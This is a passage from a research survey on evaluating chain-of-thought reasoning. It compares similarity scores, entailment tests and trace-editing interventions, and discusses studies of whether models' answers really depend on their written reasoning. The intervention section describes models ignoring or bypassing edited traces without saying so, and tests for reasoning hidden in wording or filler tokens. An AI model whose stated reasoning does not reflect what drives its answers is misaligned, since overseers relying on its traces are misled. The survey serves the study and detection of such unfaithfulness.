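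Similarity to the correct answer also predicted accuracy, but for a reason unrelated to whether the text supported that answer. GPT-2 mostly chose the answer whose key word appeared most often in the "then" parts of the rules, and replacing the "if" parts with nonsense did not change its performance. Extra text helped mainly by mentioning the right word more often. Repeating the correct answer four times raised accuracy above 80 percent. The text could therefore resemble the answer and influence GPT-2's choice without justifying the answer.

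The overall relationship was also modest. Problem difficulty explained 2.7 percent of the variation in accuracy, and adding Betz and colleagues' three similarity measures raised this to 9.8 percent.

### The Alignment Score

A more recent method combines NLI with a model solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, a different team from the one behind SNCSE, propose an Alignment Score that compares the structure of a trace with that of a reference trace. Despite the name, the score does not use cosine similarity. It takes four steps:

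1. An NLI model estimates the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality for every pair of steps in the trace.
2. The entropy of the three probabilities, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures how uncertain the NLI model is about each pair.
3. Dividing each entropy by their sum turns them into a distribution, p. The reference trace gives a second distribution, q.
4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence D measures the difference between p and q, and the score is 100 × (1 − D).

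The divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

D = ½ KL(q ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m)

The second step discards which label the NLI model favored, the information that matters most for support. The entropy is 0.57 whether the model gives a probability of 0.90 to entailment or to contradiction, with 0.05 for each of the other two labels. A trace whose steps contradict one another could therefore get a perfect score for matching a reference whose steps entail one another, as long as the model was equally confident about both.

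The published formula also doesn't fully match the results. A trace with only one pair of steps has one entropy, and dividing it by itself gives 1, so the divergence would be 0 and the score 100. Wang and colleagues describe their shortest traces as having a single pair but report average scores between 75 and 82 for them, so the actual calculation must differ from the formula.

To validate the score, Wang and colleagues gave eight models 1,024 multiple-choice science questions, along with a reference trace to imitate. The models' average scores correlated strongly with their results on three benchmarks, with coefficients of 0.83 to 0.88, so stronger models imitated the reference traces more closely. But this correlation is weak evidence that the score can separate a sound trace from a faulty one by the same model. The averages ranged only from 76 to 84, while the scores of individual traces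 from a single model had a standard deviation of about 16.

A second test is closer to that question. Each model wrote several traces per problem, and Wang and colleagues tried different ways of choosing one. Here they used cosine similarity to count how often neighbouring steps changed topic and how often a step repeated an earlier one. The table shows the average accuracy over the eight models.

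| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary trace | 75.9% |
| Trace with the fewest changes of topic | 75.9% |
| Trace with the fewest repeated steps | 75.4% |
| Majority vote over the traces | 76.3% |
| Trace with the highest Alignment Score | 76.8% |
| Majority vote, then the highest Alignment Score | 76.7% |

Choosing a trace by cosine similarity was no better than taking one ordinary trace. The Alignment Score beat the majority vote by about half a point, but random variation could explain a gain of that size. The last method in the table picks a trace that agrees with the majority vote. It can change the answer only when the vote is tied, yet it also appears to gain 0.4 points.

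A language-model judge tended to rate traces with high Alignment Scores above those chosen by ordinary majority vote. In one comparison, it rated them more coherent in 28.5 percent of cases and less coherent in 12 percent, with the rest tied. But the judge's input also included the reference trace, so its ratings may reflect the same resemblance that the score measures. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a guarantee of truth or accuracy.

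An earlier version of the work, *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), divided the task more clearly. It used cosine similarity to detect topic changes and an NLI model to detect when the last step contradicted the conclusion.

### Where similarity is useful

Cosine similarity is well suited to detecting repetition and changes of topic because both depend on how closely pieces of text resemble each other. The table gives ROSCOE's results with all-mpnet-base-v2, which was not specially trained on damaged solutions, to show what an evaluator can expect without such training. It uses Repetition-Step for duplicated steps and Faithfulness-Step for the other two errors.

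| Dataset | Duplicated step | Step from another solution | Removed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC | 1.000 | 0.785 | −0.040 |
| EntailmentBank | 0.909 | 0.786 | −0.005 |
| ProofWriter | 0.631 | 0.771 | 0.165 |
| MATH | 0.932 | 0.362 | 0.070 |
| AQUA | 0.982 | 0.152 | 0.106 |

Similarity scores clearly detected steps from another solution in science, common-sense and logic problems. These steps were harder to detect in mathematics, probably because equations from different problems look alike. The scores barely detected removed steps in any subject, since the remaining steps were still about the problem. Similarity could therefore help identify a trace that belongs to a different question or shorten one that repeats itself, but it would usually miss a gap in the argument.

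Repetition means different things depending on how a model produced the text. In one of Betz and colleagues' methods, GPT-2 wrote four sentences in sequence, with the earlier ones as context. About half of these texts were one sentence repeated four times, which suggests that the model was stuck, and the less repetitive texts helped more. In another method, GPT-2 wrote the four sentences independently, and the more repetitive texts helped more. Agreement between independent attempts suggests confidence, an idea that some methods for detecting hallucinations also use.

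Similarity is also more informative when the evaluator has a correct solution to compare with. One ROSCOE score flags steps that resemble neither the problem nor a reference solution. On the human-judged GSM8K traces, with ordinary SimCSE embeddings, it reached a Somers' D of 0.712 for faulty logic, far higher than any score computed without a reference. Part of this advantage may come from detecting wrong answers, because the reference solution contains the right answer.

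The advantage did not extend to e-SNLI, a dataset in which models explain how two sentences are related, where the same score had a Somers' D of 0.001 for faulty logic. Grade-school math problems usually have one natural solution, so a trace that departs from it is often wrong. But an explanation in ordinary language can take many forms, and a good one may differ greatly from the reference.

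## Does testing for entailment measure support better?

ROSCOE's NLI scores only measure contradiction between pairs of sentences. A more direct test is to have an NLI model judge whether the premises entail the conclusion. On artificial errors, this test handles negation much better than similarity does, but it is only slightly better on the logical mistakes that language models make themselves.

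### How an NLI model compares two texts

An embedding model processes each text separately, and the evaluator then compares two finished vectors. The usual NLI model is a cross-encoder, which, as Lee and Hockenmaier explain, encodes both texts at once in a single network. It can therefore relate each word of the premise to each word of the hypothesis before it produces any score. Its last layer gives one number z for each label, and a standard formula turns the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

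P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the numbers are 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The premise and the hypothesis have different roles, so swapping them can change the result. A good model labels "Ana reaches the dock at 9:10" as entailing "Ana reaches the dock after 9:00", and labels the reverse neutral. If someone adds "not" to the hypothesis, the probability should move from entailment to contradiction. The model can also take all three ferry facts as one premise, so it can judge together the facts that prove the answer only in combination. But a trace that only restates its answer still passes the test.

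Evaluators can lose these advantages in the way they use the probabilities. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) checks a model's explanation against a reference meaning by testing entailment in both directions and keeping the higher probability. That is reasonable for checking whether two texts are compatible, but an answer that claims more than its trace would pass. Wu, Yuan and colleagues, in *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, drop the neutral label and calculate

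P′ = P(entailment) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

They accept a reasoning point if P′ is at least 0.5. Suppose the premise is "Ana's car is blue", the hypothesis is "Ana misses the ferry", and the model gives probabilities of 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. P′ is then 0.67, so the irrelevant premise counts as support.

### ReCEval: testing each step

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, apply entailment to the separate steps of a trace. A program first splits each sentence into units, each with its own subject and verb, and uses position and words such as "so" and "because" to decide which unit is the conclusion. In the ferry trace, one step might be:

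[Ana leaves at 8:30] and [the drive takes 40 minutes], so [she reaches the dock at 9:10].

ReCEval then measures whether the step is correct in three ways:

- The entailment test joins the premises within the step and takes the probability that they entail its conclusion.
- The contradiction test compares the conclusion with each statement in the problem and each earlier conclusion, and subtracts the highest probability of contradiction from 1.
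- The information test measures how much easier the premises make it for a language model to generate the conclusion. If they raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.20, the score is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0.

For each test, the trace's score is the score of its weakest step, so sound steps can't offset a faulty one as they can in an average. ReCEval separately measures informativeness, which estimates how much each step helps to predict the answer and is closer to utility than to support.

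The entailment and contradiction tests can miss an invented premise because neither compares a step's premises with the problem. Suppose the problem says "the drive takes 40 minutes" and a step reads, "Ana leaves at 8:30 and the drive takes 10 minutes, so she reaches the dock at 8:40." The step passes the entailment test because its premises entail its conclusion. The contradiction test checks only the conclusion, and "she reaches the dock at 8:40" contradicts "the drive takes 40 minutes" only if the model also considers when Ana left.

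### A harder test for similarity

Golovneva and colleagues introduced errors into EntailmentBank solutions, partly by changing facts copied from the problem. Prasad and colleagues noticed that these errors are easy to find, because a changed fact no longer matches the problem. They built a harder set by changing only the conclusions derived in each solution.

One test example explains why the Moon orbits Earth. In the original version of the test, the error changes the copied fact "earth is a kind of planet" to "earth is not a planet", which lowers one of ROSCOE's similarity scores from 0.86 to 0.24. In the harder version, the copied facts stay intact and the conclusion becomes "moon does not orbit earth". The similarity score then falls only to 0.67, while ReCEval's score falls from 0.91 to 0.25.

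The table gives Somers' D on the original errors and then on the harder ones. BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching their individual words using embeddings. The ROSCOE embedding row shows the better of its two groups of scores.

| Method | Negated statement | Irrelevant statement | Swapped statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.07 |
| ROSCOE, embeddings | 0.92 → 0.40 | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.22 |
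| ROSCOE, NLI | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.40 → 0.20 | −0.05 → 0.16 |
| ReCEval | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.39 |

On the original negations, ROSCOE's embedding scores did as well as its NLI scores. On the harder negations, both groups of embedding scores reached only 0.40, even though their embedding model was trained on damaged solutions. Much of their success on the original negations evidently came from detecting that a copied sentence had changed.

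ReCEval's results are less uniform than the table suggests, because Prasad and colleagues report the best of its three tests for each error. The separate results on the harder errors are:

| ReCEval test | Negated | Irrelevant | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment within the step | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Contradiction with earlier statements | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Information | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

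The information test is very good at detecting irrelevant conclusions but barely distinguishes a conclusion from its negation. Embeddings have a similar weakness. The reason may be that premises about the Moon's orbit make a language model more likely to generate any sentence about the Moon's orbit, including a false one. The test also needs a language model trained on correct solutions from the same dataset, which an evaluator may not have.

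Swaps are the most direct check of direction, because they exchange a conclusion with a statement it came from. "Moons orbit planets and Earth is a planet, so the Moon orbits Earth" might become "The Moon orbits Earth and Earth is a planet, so moons orbit planets." The entailment test should reject the second version, since one moon orbiting a planet doesn't show that all moons do. The test's Somers' D on swaps was 0.38, which means it ranked the intact solution higher in only 69 percent of pairs, assuming no ties. This NLI model reads the texts in order, so it could recognise direction, but it often failed to.

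### Why real traces are harder

On the GSM8K traces in which experts had labelled the models' own mistakes, ReCEval's best test scored 0.25 on logical errors, which means it ranked the sound trace higher in only about 62 percent of pairs. No method did better, but ROSCOE's NLI scores (0.22) and the better group of its embedding scores (0.18) were close. When a trace contradicted a fact in the problem, ReCEval scored 0.37, again only slightly above ROSCOE's NLI scores (0.34).

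Arithmetic is one reason for the poor results. To test whether an 8:30 departure and a 40-minute drive entail an arrival at 9:10, the model has to add the times. On arithmetic errors, ReCEval's entailment test scored 0.18 and its best correctness test scored 0.24. ROSCOE's repetition scores reached 0.44, probably because repetition again accompanied other problems. Prasad and colleagues suggest leaving arithmetic to a calculator.

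A strict entailment test also gives low scores to steps that rely on unstated premises. For example, a trace might include the step "She reaches the dock at 9:10, so she misses the ferry" without repeating the 9:00 departure time given in the problem. Her arrival time alone doesn't entail that she misses the ferry. The departure time can be added from the problem, but ordinary knowledge is harder to supply. Few traces include the fact that a ferry leaves without late passengers, for example.

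The evaluator could add earlier steps to the premise, but this made ReCEval's entailment test worse:

| Earlier steps in the premise | Negated | Irrelevant | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| One | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Two | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

A perfect test would still accept every sound step, so the added text apparently causes the NLI model to make errors. Many NLI datasets consist of short sentence pairs, so training on them prepares a model poorly for a premise several paragraphs long.

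Results also depend on how the program divides the trace into steps. For swapped statements, Somers' D was 0.38 when each sentence was a step, 0.28 when each unit was a step, and 0.13 when the whole trace was one step. Very small steps separate conclusions from their premises, and treating the trace as one step tests only its last conclusion.

The entailment test works considerably better when the reasoning is divided into better units. EntailmentBank includes proof trees that show exactly which statements lead to each conclusion. When Prasad and colleagues took the units from these trees, the test improved from 0.37 to 0.54 on swaps and from 0.71 to 0.89 on irrelevant conclusions. Part of this gain comes from having the right premises and no others. Ordinary traces don't include such trees, so finding the relevant premises is a large part of the task.

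The weakest-step rule becomes harder to use as traces get longer. If a test wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound steps and its errors are independent, a sound trace of 20 steps has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one rejected step. Long traces also include mistakes that the model later corrects. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing step-level measures give these steps low scores, even if the correction is right. Under the weakest-step rule, one such step could give a valid argument a low score.

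### Word overlap as a shortcut

NLI models can have the same weakness as similarity measures if they learn that shared words usually mean entailment. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) found this in InferSent, an NLI system that embeds the two sentences separately and gives both embeddings to a trained classifier. InferSent was right 85 percent of the time on SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, but only half the time on pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". It labelled most pairs with identical words as entailment, including those that were contradictions.

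The training data encouraged this habit. A third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions, but only 8.5 percent of the 1,000 pairs with the most shared words are. When Dasgupta and colleagues added 40,000 comparison sentences to the training set, accuracy on new comparisons rose above 99 percent with no loss on SNLI. So the architecture could represent the difference, but fitting the original data rarely required it.

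*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested the shortcut more broadly with HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models it tested were all trained on MNLI, another large NLI dataset, in which 2,158 examples fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

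All four models were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. BERT, the strongest model, scored 0 percent on sentences with the subject and object swapped. People recruited online averaged 76 percent on a sample of HANS and were about equally accurate whether or not the answer was entailment, so difficult sentences alone do not explain the models' lopsided errors.

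BERT also scored 0 percent on HANS pairs such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". Long reasoning traces contain sentences with the same structure, such as "If Ana left at 8:10, she would catch the ferry". An NLI model with this weakness could classify that sentence as support for "Ana catches the ferry", even though Ana left at 8:30.

Extra training examples again helped. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentences built from the same templates, most models did very well on HANS. But when the added data left out passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, BERT labeled every such sentence in the test as non-entailment, probably because it had learned to give passives in general that label.

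The shortcut still appears when researchers train BERT in the ordinary way. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a way to find and correct such shortcuts, reports that BERT trained this way was 9.5 percent accurate on HANS sentence pairs that share words but lack entailment. The correction raised accuracy to 54.3 percent, roughly chance, with large differences between training runs.

BERT is small and old, so these figures are weak evidence about current large language models. ReCEval used a larger and newer NLI model, trained on MNLI and several other datasets. Its good results on negation and poor results on swaps are consistent with the model relying on shared words, since a swap changes none of them. But a swapped conclusion is often a true statement from the problem, which could also explain why the model fails to reject it.

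### Language models as judges

An evaluator can also ask a general language model whether the premises support the conclusion. This LLM judge can use background knowledge and do arithmetic without special training. In a small test on 50 traces, Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to rate entailment from 0 to 1. It scored 0.91 on negated statements and 0.38 on swaps, almost the same as the NLI model.

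The two approaches differed much more in a test reported in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024). The dataset, REVEAL, has 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three language models. Five annotators examined each answer, checking factual steps against Wikipedia paragraphs and judging whether logical steps followed from the question and the earlier steps.

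The table gives macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so rare labels count as much as common ones. F1 combines precision (the share of items the verifier gives a label that actually have it) with recall (the share of items with that label that the verifier finds).

| Verifier | Does the paragraph support the claim? | Does it support, contradict or neither? | Does the step follow logically? |
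|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model (T5, 11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at checking a claim against a paragraph and the worst at checking logical steps. About four in five logical steps were correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would score about 44, only slightly less than the NLI model's 47.3. Such models train on tasks that resemble checking a claim against a paragraph, whereas checking a logical step may require combining several earlier statements. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that ready-made NLI models may be unsuitable for judging validity, even though both ROSCOE and ReCEval use them for this purpose.

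Unstated knowledge also caused problems in the factual task. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by the paragraphs. Of these, 21 were true, and for 13 of those the paragraph was relevant but the reader needed further knowledge or reasoning to connect it to the claim. In one case, the reader needed to know that "ACM" stands for "Association for Computing Machinery".

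The judges did better when they assessed each step separately. When they rejected an answer if they judged any step faulty, instead of giving one overall verdict, macro-F1 for whole answers rose from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3 and from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM 2. This rule suits REVEAL, where 80 percent of answers contain a fault, but it could produce many false alarms on better reasoning.

REVEAL's labels are also less certain than they appear from the scores. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18 percent of the answers because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. The verifiers were therefore not tested on the most disputed cases.

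### Which way do judges err?

The LLM judges in REVEAL tended to accept too many logical steps. Jacovi and colleagues report F1 scores above 85 percent for correct steps but only about 33 to 47 percent for incorrect ones. (PaLM 2 must have scored above this range on incorrect steps, since its macro-F1 of 77.6 requires both scores to exceed 55.) The NLI model rejected too many steps.

One possible reason for accepting bad steps is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All ferries float, and the Aurora floats, so the Aurora is a ferry" is invalid but easy to accept if the Aurora really is a ferry. People make this mistake more often under time pressure. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports similar errors in InferSent.

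The REVEAL results fit belief bias, but general leniency could also explain them. The judges' prompts contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, so the lean towards acceptance didn't come from an imbalance in the examples. A direct test would use invalid steps with true conclusions and valid steps with false ones. A judge with belief bias would accept too many of the invalid steps and reject too many of the valid ones.

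Some prompts make this confusion more likely by combining several questions. *SAFE* (2026) asks a judge whether a step is logically sound, whether retrieved passages support its facts, and whether it moves efficiently towards the answer. A single verdict on all three would mix support with utility, so an evaluator measuring support needs a separate verdict on the logic.

Wu and colleagues tested whether reasoning supports a decision, using 1,872 reasoning points that small language models wrote about loan applicants. They counted a point as failing to support the decision if it was negative but the model offered it in favour of a positive decision, or the reverse. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for detecting false facts and points that don't support the decision. "Fine-tuned" means further trained on other examples from the same dataset.

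| Model | False fact | Lack of support | Lack of support, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (NLI) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa (NLI) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.52 | Not tested |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o was good at finding false facts but close to chance at finding points that failed to support the decision. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asked only for a yes-or-no answer on whether one text implied the other. A steady job is a good reason to approve a loan, but it doesn't imply that the bank should approve it. The NLI models did somewhat better, although they test for entailment, which is just as strict a standard for this kind of inductive support.

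Fine-tuning almost solved the task, but a model can do well on this dataset by learning which facts count for or against a borrower, which would not help it judge a proof. Wu and colleagues also found that some language models judged their own reasoning differently from other models' reasoning, and that fine-tuning reduced this self-evaluation bias. An evaluator can avoid the bias by using a judge other than the model that wrote the trace.

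### Combining NLI models and judges

NLI models can also compare several traces with one another. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, sampled five responses to each question and measured how much their sentences entailed or contradicted one another. Adding this measure to a count of matching answers raised F1 for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points. But agreement between traces doesn't show that any of them supports its conclusion, since all five can repeat the same invalid argument.

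*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and an NLI model together to check the steps in a single trace, produced by a model that searches for documents to answer a question. GPT-4.1-mini first checks that the step addresses the right subject, then finds a short quotation in the retrieved text that bears on the step's claim. The NLI model decides whether the quotation entails the claim. StepGap reports a missing link in the evidence if the result is neutral, and a contradicted claim if the result is a contradiction. Using a short quotation avoids the long premises that weakened ReCEval's entailment test.

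Two annotators labelled 181 steps, and 59 percent had a gap in their evidence. The table shows F1 for finding those steps. The last row is the calculated F1 for a checker that flags every step.

| Checker | F1 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| NLI model alone, with all the evidence | 61.7 (54.3–68.2) |
| MiniCheck, an existing fact-checking model | 67.3 (58.3–73.2) |
| GPT-5-mini at every stage | 69.2 (63.0–75.1) |
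| GPT-4.1-mini at every stage | 70.1 (63.5–76.2) |
| StepGap | 72.0 (65.6–77.8) |
| Flagging every step | 74 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show that the combination beats a judge alone, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. F1 is also a poor guide, because gaps are so common that flagging every step scores higher than any checker. GPT-5-mini nearly did that, flagging 88 percent of steps and giving the same reason each time, that the evidence was irrelevant. This is the opposite of the leniency in REVEAL, so an evaluator can't assume that judges always err in the same direction.

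The false positive rate is more informative. StepGap's precision of 71.0 percent and recall of 73.1 percent imply that it wrongly flagged about 43 percent of sound steps, compared with about 46 percent for GPT-4.1-mini alone. Ji and colleagues report a large difference in balanced accuracy, 60.6 percent for StepGap and 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but the precision and recall they report imply about 65 and 63 percent.

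StepGap also tests each piece of evidence separately. When it finds no suitable quotation for a final answer, it tries earlier passages one at a time and accepts the answer if any of them entails it. An answer that follows only from two passages together would fail, although the NLI model could have taken both as one premise.

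## What does changing the reasoning reveal about its link to the answer?

Similarity scores and entailment tests are based only on the text, so they give the same result whether the model used its reasoning or had already chosen an answer. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, an evaluator has to change the reasoning and see how the model responds.

### Editing one step

In the ferry problem, a basic intervention has four steps:

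1. Save the model's trace and its answer, "Ana misses the ferry".
2. In the trace, change "the drive takes 40 minutes" to "the drive takes 20 minutes". Leave the question as it was.
3. Delete everything after the edit and let the model continue to a new answer.
4. Compare the two answers.

With a 20-minute drive, Ana arrives at 8:50, so a model that relies on its trace should now answer "catches".

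If the model still answers "misses", it may have taken the answer straight from the question, corrected the trace to match the 40 minutes still given in the question, or used the 20 minutes but added incorrectly. The new continuation sometimes shows which of these happened, but a model can ignore the edit without mentioning it.

The third step matters because later sentences often repeat the result of earlier ones. If the evaluator leaves "she reaches the dock at 9:10" in the trace, the model can take the answer from that sentence. The edit may then not change the answer, even though the original 40 minutes led to 9:10.

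Checking only whether the answer flips discards information about smaller changes. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, instead measure how much less likely the original answer becomes:

s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here q is the question, r the original trace, r′ the edited trace and a the original answer. If the probability of "misses" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the score is ln 19, or about 2.9. A score of s means that the original answer is e^s times less likely after the edit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.60 scores 0.50 without changing the most likely answer, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 scores only 0.04 but can change it.

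LIFT has the model rewrite an irrelevant fact from a similar domain in the style of one reasoning step, then replaces that step with it, one step at a time. The table shows three versions of the score for two models that Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned on correct final answers. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

| What happens to the trace | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA |
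|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a step and regenerate the rest | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Replace a step and keep the rest | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Remove the step and everything after it | 3.95 | 0.21 | 3.47 | 0.15 |

Both models relied on their traces far more for arithmetic than for the yes-or-no questions, where replacing a step hardly affected the answer. Removing text had the largest effect because it also removed every later step, including the one that states the result.

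### Four early tests

Many of these procedures go back to Lanham and colleagues, who tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces were short, with four sentences on average. They used four tests:

- **Truncation.** They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the remaining sentences did not change it.
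- **Inserted mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the tested model continued from there.
- **Paraphrase.** A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the tested model continued. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information that a human reader would miss.
- **Filler tokens.** They replaced the trace with a row of dots. A rise in accuracy would suggest that the model benefits from extra computation that it does not write down.

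Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, and paraphrasing the reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. This suggests that the benefit of the reasoning comes mostly from its content.

The effects of truncating the reasoning and inserting mistakes varied widely by subject. Lanham and colleagues summarised each test by plotting how often the answer matched the original against how much of the original trace remained, then measuring the area above the curve. A value of 0 means the answer never changed.

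| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without → with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The model's answers on LogiQA depended heavily on its reasoning traces, although the traces improved accuracy by only about one point. On HellaSwag, the traces lowered accuracy, yet the answers depended on them more than they did for the science questions. An answer can therefore depend on reasoning that does not improve accuracy.

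One of the edited traces shows how an answer can depend on a trace that does not support it. In the question, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2 percent. The inserted mistake changed 24 percent to 20 percent, and the model correctly calculated 6 percent from the altered figure. Since 6 percent was not one of the options, it chose 4.67 percent. The edit changed the answer, but the edited trace does not support 4.67 percent even as an approximation, because 7.2 is closer to 6.

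### Do the scores partly measure accuracy?

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a score that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning.

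Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison with three families of open models. Some small models gave the same answer with and without a trace mainly because they preferred a particular letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options.

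The corrected score was closely related to accuracy. The correction raised R², the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and they caution against using this score to measure faithfulness.

The correction may create much of this relationship. Suppose each question has four options, and compare two models that never change their answers when they write a trace. One always chooses A, so it chooses the same letter after shuffling, and its corrected score is 1/1 = 1. The other always knows the right answer. Shuffling leaves that answer under the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so the corrected score is about 1/0.25 = 4. The formula gives the accurate model a higher unfaithfulness score, even though neither model uses its trace.

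Accuracy also limits the uncorrected score. On ARC Easy, the model is right 96 percent of the time both with and without a trace, so it must give the same correct answer to at least 92 percent of the questions, and no more than 8 percent of its answers can change. On AQuA, accuracy rose from 28 to 43 percent, so at least 15 percent of the answers must have changed.

If a model answers an easy question equally well without a trace, it does not need one, so the score is suitable for an evaluator who only wants to measure dependence. The score can mislead an evaluator who treats it as a measure of faithfulness, because the model may carry out internally the same steps that it writes down. The trace is then accurate even though removing it has no effect.

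Bentham and colleagues compared only answers given with and without a trace. Their objection probably applies to truncation and inserted mistakes too, because Lanham and colleagues found that the score from this comparison predicted the results of both. It applies less directly to tests that require a specific new answer after the edit.

### Edits with one correct consequence

When an evaluator edits reasoning written in ordinary prose, it may be unclear what the model should then answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks in which a program can calculate the answer from the written reasoning. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns 2y. For an input of 3, the written reasoning gives y = 4 and the answer is 8. If the evaluator changes the reasoning to y = 7, only 14 follows from it. A model that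 still answers 8 probably used the function instead of the edited reasoning.

The study tested 12 open models on four tasks. In the first, a model grades a chemistry answer by ticking items on a checklist, and the ticks determine the grade. In the other three, it checks a claim through yes-or-no questions, checks a statement with a database-style query on a table, or traces a short piece of code. Before the model's reasoning is edited, the program tests whether the answer follows from it, which is a form of support. After the edit, the program tests whether the model follows the changed reasoning.

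The table shows how often the answer followed from the written reasoning, averaged over the 12 models.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first and last columns, which is large for three of the tasks. But the last column requires the model to follow its reasoning both before and after the edit, so that figure can never be higher than the first. If a model followed its reasoning 80 percent of the time, independently before and after the edit, it would do so both times in 64 percent of cases, leaving a gap of 16 points even if edits made no difference.

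Comparing the first two columns is fairer. Agreement fell by about 15 points in fact-checking and code and only slightly in chemistry, but it rose for tables, where the models' answers often did not follow from their own queries.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, shows the clearest sign of bypassing its trace. Its answers to the code problems followed from its own traces 74 percent of the time, but from the edited traces only 17 percent. A model that is good at code can calculate the result from the function, so it has little need for the trace.

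In a further experiment, eight models passed their reasoning to a program, which calculated the answer. The gap between the first and last columns fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty calculating the answer. However, the models now only have to copy the edited reasoning into a request. The experiment shows that they can usually do this, but it no longer tests how they get from their reasoning to their own answers.

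Training can also increase support without increasing dependence. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed edited reasoning. In fact-checking, the share of answers that followed from the model's own checklist rose from 72 to 93 percent, but the share that followed from the checklist both before and after an edit stayed at about 30 percent.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This difference may have little to do with the direction of the edit, because only reasoning that a model had got wrong needed correcting, and those questions were probably harder.

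### Testing only correct answers

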